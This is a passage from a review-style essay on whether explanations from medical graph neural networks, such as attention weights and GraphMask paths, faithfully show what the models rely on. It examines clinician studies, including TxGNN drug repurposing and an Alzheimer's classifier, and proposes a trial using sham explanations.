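A score that stays the same every time a model is retrained may still have nothing to do with the disease. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' outcomes, P-NET could no longer predict them, yet its importance scores were still reproducible from run to run. These scores reflected the structure of the network, in which some nodes receive far more information than others. The researchers therefore compared each node's real score with its score under shuffled outcomes. The androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, scored clearly higher with the real outcomes, but TP53, a well-known cancer gene, scored no higher than expected from its position in the network.

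Average attention has a similar weakness: it tends to be lower for nodes with many neighbours, regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers could apply the same correction by training a GAT several times on real diagnoses and several times on shuffled ones. If a connection gets a high weight in both cases, the graph's structure is probably the reason. Connections that get a high weight only with the real diagnoses are better candidates for laboratory experiments.

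## What clinicians' judgement of the explanations shows

Medical researchers often ask clinicians to judge a model's explanations. Some studies test whether clinicians find an explanation reasonable, others whether it matches the evidence an expert would choose, and a few whether it helps people make better decisions. The results can differ, because a doctor may find an explanation sensible and still make the same mistakes with it as without it.

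None of these questions directly tests faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, ratings and agreement with experts are evidence of plausibility, and better decisions show only that an explanation is useful.

Researchers can better test whether explanations show what a model relies on by showing them to people and then asking what the model would predict for a new or altered case. If the explanations omit something the model relies on, people should often guess wrong. Of the clinician studies below, only the one on Alzheimer's disease included such a task.

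### Ratings of attention maps

Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, asked 12 rehabilitation specialists to rate 100 randomly selected attention maps. Their model assigns patients with rare diseases to one of four risk levels during rehabilitation. The data came from 2,847 patients with 156 diseases.

The model connects similar patients in a graph and calculates the strength of those connections with a similarity formula, not attention weights. Its attention weights apply to points in time and types of data, such as laboratory results and clinical notes. The study therefore doesn't show how clinicians would judge the weights a GAT gives to neighbouring patients.

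| What the specialists rated | Mean score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Consistency with domain knowledge | 4.01 |
| Clinical relevance | 3.82 |
| Actionability | 3.54 |
| Potential to mislead | 2.31 |

The specialists found the maps fairly sensible but less helpful for deciding what to do. They also noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features for no clear clinical reason.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out whether the maps were informative or merely looked plausible, but clinicians' ratings can't answer that. In one example, the map for a 34-year-old woman with a muscle disease showed high attention on physiological measurements in the early weeks and on functional assessments later. Clinicians found this reasonable because she was unstable at first and then recovered, but they would probably have said the same of a map drawn by hand to show that shift.

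The formula for attention over time gives another reason for caution. The weight that week $t$ gives to week $t'$ is

$$\beta_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^{\top}k_{t'}/\sqrt{d} + \varphi(t-t')\right)}{\sum_s \exp\left(q_t^{\top}k_s/\sqrt{d} + \varphi(t-s)\right)}$$

The vectors $q$ and $k$ come from the patient's data, and $d$ is their length. The term $\varphi$ depends only on how far apart the two weeks are, so it can increase the attention on recent measurements for every patient, regardless of the values measured. A doctor would find it sensible for a map to emphasise recent data, but the emphasis may not reflect anything about that patient.

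The attention layers improved the model's performance. Its F1 score fell from 0.845 to 0.804 without attention over time, and to 0.777 without attention between data types. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the weights could therefore explain something about the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that any particular map is right.

The published scores are averages over all the maps, so they don't show whether specialists rated maps lower when the model was wrong. The model was 86.7% accurate on its test patients, so about 13 of 100 randomly chosen maps would have accompanied a wrong prediction. The researchers could have compared the ratings of those maps with the ratings of the others. If specialists had rated both groups equally highly, the maps would be no help in spotting errors.

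Zhao and colleagues warn that attention weights may not reflect what influenced a prediction, and they recommend comparing them with SHAP or gradients. Yet in their discussion they claim that the weights let clinicians see which patient comparisons drove a risk assessment. The attention maps can't show that, because the model has no attention over patients.

### Experts who agree with the model's reasons

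Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, tested a different kind of explanation. Their GNN uses a patient graph to classify people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. It has no attention weights. To explain a prediction, the researchers take away one feature $x_i$ and measure how much the probability of the predicted class $y$ changes:

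$$\text{influence}_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus x_i)$$

They do the same for whole groups of features, such as all the brain imaging data, and for all the edges to patients with a given diagnosis. The explanation is a kind of removal test, so it is more likely to be faithful than an attention map, although it shares the weaknesses of other removal tests.

Eleven experts in Sweden took part, including geriatricians, neuroradiologists and neuropsychologists. They saw five cases, all of which the model had classified correctly. For each case, they made their own diagnosis, then saw the model's prediction and the explanation for it, and said whether they agreed.

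The experts' own diagnoses were right in 43 of 55 responses. They judged both the model's prediction and its reasons correct in 71% of responses, accepted the prediction but not the reasons in 14%, and thought the prediction was wrong in 15%.

About eight responses called the model's prediction wrong, and they were mistaken, since all five predictions were correct. Eight of the 12 responses with a wrong diagnosis also called the prediction wrong, so nearly all the rejections seem to have come from experts who had misdiagnosed the patient. The experts' opinion of the model's reasoning depended heavily on whether they agreed with its prediction.

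Tekkesinoglu and Pudas included no wrong predictions, so the 71% figure also doesn't show how experts would react to one. They acknowledge that including some might have changed the figure, and that explanations of misclassified cases might still look rational.

The experts' objections were more informative than their agreement. One expert asked, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" In the dataset, men accounted for 58% of the records with mild impairment and 47% of the healthy ones, and the model may well have learned to use this difference. If so, the explanation was accurate, the expert was right to find the reason a poor one, and an explanation that convinced every expert would have hidden the problem.

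Tekkesinoglu and Pudas suggest asking experts how much each type of data should count and building the graph accordingly, so that the model relies less on demographic data. This would change the model itself, so an accurate explanation of it would change too.

### When experts guess what the model will do

The experts next saw five new cases without the model's answers and guessed what it would predict and which features it would rely on. They got the prediction right in 35 of 55 responses, but it is hard to say how much the earlier explanations helped, because an expert could have ignored them and simply given a diagnosis. A comparison group that had never seen the explanations would have shown their effect.

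When experts had guessed the model's prediction correctly, they also guessed which evidence the model had used to support it, and they named brain imaging five times. In all five cases, the model had treated imaging as evidence against its prediction. The experts seem to have assumed that the model reasoned as they would.

The clinicians also gave a median rating of 8 out of 10 for understanding how the model reached its decisions, although more than a third of their guesses about its predictions were wrong. A high rating for understanding is therefore poor evidence that people know what a model will do. The median rating for trusting the model's judgement was only 5.

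### Explanations designed to sound right

Researchers can also design an explanation to match what doctors expect. Abe, Tago and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Estimating Pathogenicity of Genetic Variants Using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, built a deep-learning model for graph data that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. It explains each prediction in sentences, such as a statement that a database lists nearby variants as harmful. The system ranks the sentences by

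$$\text{X-Factor} = \text{sigmoid}(\text{contribution} \times \text{importance})$$

The contribution is the model's score for a piece of evidence, and the importance reflects how much physicians care about that type of evidence. Suppose one piece of evidence has a contribution of 0.5 and an importance of 1, and another has a contribution of 0.2 and an importance of 3. The products are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second ranks higher although it contributed less to the prediction.

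This is a reasonable way to write a readable report. But if physicians rated the explanations highly, their ratings would partly reflect preferences the researchers had already put into the formula. Abe and colleagues did not ask physicians to rate the explanations.

They also trained separate models for prediction and explanation. The prediction model, which reached 94% accuracy, could not use information about the variant in question from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, because ClinVar also supplied the correct answers. The explanation model could use that information, so a physician who read an explanation alongside the accuracy figure would be seeing one model's explanation and another model's accuracy.

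### Better decisions with TxGNN

The most encouraging study of decisions concerns TxGNN, a model that predicts new uses for existing drugs. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained it on a knowledge graph with about 123,500 nodes, including drugs, diseases and proteins. TxGNN's GNN averages the messages a node receives from neighbours with the same type of relation to it, so it has no attention weights.

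Its explanations come from GraphMask, a post-hoc method that adds a gate $z$ to every message in the trained model:

$$\hat{m} = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

The original message $m$ passes through if $z$ is 1, but if $z$ is 0, GraphMask replaces it with a learned vector $b$ shared by all edges of that type in that layer. GraphMask learns to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. The edges whose gates stay open form the explanation, which the user sees as paths between the drug and the disease. A short path might run from a drug to the protein it targets, then to a disease associated with that protein.

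Huang and colleagues tested this selection on the model before asking human judges. They kept only the edges with an importance score above 0.5, about 15% of the total. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model ranks drugs, barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the selected edges are sufficient for the model's overall performance, although the test doesn't check each path that a user sees.

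The human study had 12 participants: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. For each of 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct, they judged whether the drug could treat the disease. Their accuracy was 54.2% when they saw only the prediction and the model's confidence score, and 79.2% when they also saw the paths. Their own confidence rose from 2.4 to 3.5 on a five-point scale with the paths.

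*Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each participant assessed four predictions in each of four conditions, giving 48 responses per condition. Three of the conditions displayed GraphMask's results, either as paths, as a small network around the drug and the disease, or as lists of important neighbouring nodes.

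| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | 54.2% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Also important nodes | 54.2% | 2.7 | 93 |
| Also a small network | 66.7% | 3.2 | 92 |
| Also paths | 79.2% | 3.5 | 58 |

Only the paths led to significantly better accuracy than no explanation. All three displays came from the same algorithm, though they didn't contain exactly the same information. Depending on the display, the algorithm's scores improved accuracy by 25 percentage points or not at all. An improvement in decisions therefore depends at least partly on how people read an explanation, so it can't measure the explanation's faithfulness.

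The interviews help explain the difference. Participants normally judge a drug by tracing how it connects to the disease, and the paths showed them those connections. When participants had only lists of nodes, two searched for the connections themselves, while others treated the nodes as background and filled the gaps from their own knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that people reshape an unsuitable explanation until it fits their usual way of thinking. Doctors could easily do the same with an attention map of similar patients by supplying a medical reason for each high weight.

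Some participants also had trouble distinguishing the explanation from the biology. A thicker edge was more important to the prediction, but it was easy to misread as a stronger biological relationship. Attention maps that use line thickness, such as the one for U-GAT, can be misread in the same way.

One participant strongly preferred the small network during the tutorial but favoured the paths after assessing real predictions. This change is a reason to be wary of studies in which clinicians rate explanations without using them to make decisions.

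### What TxGNN's accuracy figure leaves open

Neither paper's main text reports accuracy separately for the four wrong predictions, where a doctor most needs help. Since 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, someone who agreed with all of them would have scored 75%. Participants shown paths scored only slightly higher than that, while those shown no explanations scored much lower.

The paths may therefore have helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, or they may mainly have persuaded sceptical experts to agree. Suppose each condition had 36 responses to correct predictions and 12 to wrong ones. The splits in this table are invented but match the reported accuracy.

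| Condition | Correct predictions accepted (of 36) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 12) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 18 | 8 | 54.2% |
| Paths that mainly persuade | 36 | 2 | 79.2% |
| Paths that help people discriminate | 28 | 10 | 79.2% |

Overall accuracy rose by 25 points, but if the paths mainly persuaded people, they would still have made errors harder to catch. Huang and colleagues report that participants were more confident about correct predictions when they saw explanations. Evidence that they were not also more confident about incorrect predictions would be more reassuring.

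There is some evidence that experts don't trust the explanations blindly. Wang and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on their own medical knowledge, and that most checked the explanation even when they already had an answer. But when they didn't know the drug or the disease, they were less protected against a misleading explanation and judged it by whether it seemed medically relevant, which is a test of plausibility.

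A large knowledge graph probably contains plausible explanations for many wrong predictions too. TxGNN's graph has about eight million edges, or at least 65 per node on average, so some path is likely to connect most drugs to most diseases. For Kleefstra's syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, the model's top suggestion was the sleeping pill zolpidem. The paths led through a receptor in the brain and the prefrontal cortex, and the researchers then found reports that zolpidem, though it is a sedative, can temporarily improve alertness and speech in some neurological conditions. This may be a useful lead, but to learn how much the path adds, researchers would also need to see how often experts can find equally good support for a drug that doesn't work.

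### The argument for validating models first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing why that part mattered. The doctor has to infer the reason, and will tend to assume a sensible one. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed, and oppose requiring explanations for clinical use.

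The same gap exists in a patient graph, because an attention weight doesn't show which of a neighbour's features mattered. Doctors have long relied on results when explanations are incomplete. For example, they prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, describes arguments that clinicians may care more about whether a system performs well than about how it works, and that they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that people often turn to post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model is used in new conditions, although these explanations can be unstable and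 have had too little clinical validation.

Validation can't show a doctor which predictions are wrong. A model with 94% accuracy still misclassifies about six cases in every hundred, and Abe and colleagues argue that physicians need reasons so that they can check each result. Doctors do need a way to check, but an explanation provides one only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. None of the clinician studies above reports whether it does.

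Explanations can also expose faults that an accuracy score doesn't reveal, such as the Alzheimer's model's apparent use of gender. Ghassemi and colleagues largely accept using explanations to find such faults. They object to relying on them at the bedside, and see more value in them for people who develop and audit models. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations and follow up a suspicion with further tests, which a doctor with one patient can't do.

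The best argument for using explanations in clinical care is that some of them contain facts a doctor can check. If TxGNN links a drug to a disease through a protein, an expert can look up whether the drug targets that protein. If it does, the path may support the prediction even if the model relied on something else. Attention weights give a doctor much less to check. A doctor can read neighbour A's medical record, but the record won't show whether 0.665 was the right weight.

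There is therefore a strong case for putting validation first when explanations come from attention weights. Validation also reveals failures that explanations do not, such as the poor results of Maurer and colleagues' ECG model on a second group of people.

### Trials with faulty models

Researchers can test whether explanations falsely reassure clinicians by giving them a model with a known fault. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some predictions from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for every patient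 aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray.

Without help from a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that level, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one, and the heat maps hardly helped. The difference of about two points between using the biased model with and without heat maps was not statistically significant, although the trial can't rule out a benefit of up to about seven points.

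This result supports Ghassemi and colleagues' main point. A developer who checked the biased model's errors among patients over 80 would have found the fault at once, whereas most clinicians who saw its heat maps did not correct for it. But the heat maps did not make matters measurably worse, so the trial is stronger evidence that they fail to protect clinicians than that they cause harm by reassuring them.

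In other experiments, the effect depended on the type of explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations for antidepressants. The clinicians made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays among 220 physicians. Local explanations highlighted part of the patient's image, while global ones described how the system worked in general. When the advice was right, physicians were more accurate with local explanations, but they trusted local explanations more readily whether the advice was right or wrong.

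None of these three experiments used attention weights from a GNN, and spotting a fault may be even harder in a patient graph. A heat map that highlights a shoulder is an obvious warning if the diagnosis is pneumonia. An attention map of a patient graph highlights other patients, and almost any of them will look relevant because the researchers chose them for their similarity.

### A trial with sham explanations

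A trial could separate plausibility from faithfulness by including sham explanations, which look convincing but don't describe the model. The researchers would first test the model itself by deleting each neighbour and recording the effect, so that they know what matters before any clinician sees a map. They would then randomly assign clinicians to see one of four things with each prediction:

- the model's real attention weights
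- a sham map with the same weights assigned to different neighbours
- a ranking of neighbours by the measured effect of deleting them
- only the prediction and a confidence score.

The sham explanation has to be believable. One way to make it so is to reassign the model's weights among the patient's neighbours in order of their similarity to the patient, with the largest weight going to the most similar. The weights themselves don't change, so clinicians can't detect the sham from their size or spread. Another sham could use the weights of a GAT trained on shuffled diagnoses, which would look realistic because they come from a real GAT.

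In the high-risk version of the earlier example, the neighbours' messages are 0.1, 0.2 and 6, and the score is about 0.66, which is above the 0.5 threshold for high risk. Suppose neighbour B resembles the patient most, followed by A.

| Neighbour | Real attention weight | Sham weight | Score without this neighbour | Prediction without this neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.76 | High risk |
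| B | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.80 | High risk |
| C | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.13 | Low risk |

The researchers would ask each clinician which neighbour's removal would change the prediction to low risk. A clinician shown the real weights would probably choose A, and one shown the sham weights would choose B. Both would be wrong, because the answer is C. In the original readmission example, where the messages were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, removing A did change the prediction, so the real weights would lead to the right answer. Over many cases, the difference in accuracy between the two groups would measure how much more the real weights reveal about the model's behaviour than a plausible guess does.

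The clinicians would also rate each map and make a decision about the patient. If they rated the sham as highly as the real weights, a score like the 4.01 in the rehabilitation study would be evidence only that the explanations seem plausible. If both maps improved decisions equally, the benefit would have come from something other than the weights, such as spending more time on the case. That is a real possibility, since TxGNN's users took about three times as long with paths as without them.

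About half of the predictions should be wrong, and the researchers should report the results for those predictions separately. They should also check whether the real maps look different when the model is right, for instance because the weights are more concentrated. Clinicians could learn to use such a difference as a sign that the prediction is right, which would improve their decisions even if the map highlighted the wrong neighbours.

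Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies of graph explanations. Each condition would need about 150 independent responses to wrong predictions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share that clinicians reject. Answers from the same clinician are not independent, so a trial that collected several from each clinician would need more. Each condition in the TxGNN study had 12 responses to wrong predictions, if the wrong predictions were spread evenly across conditions.
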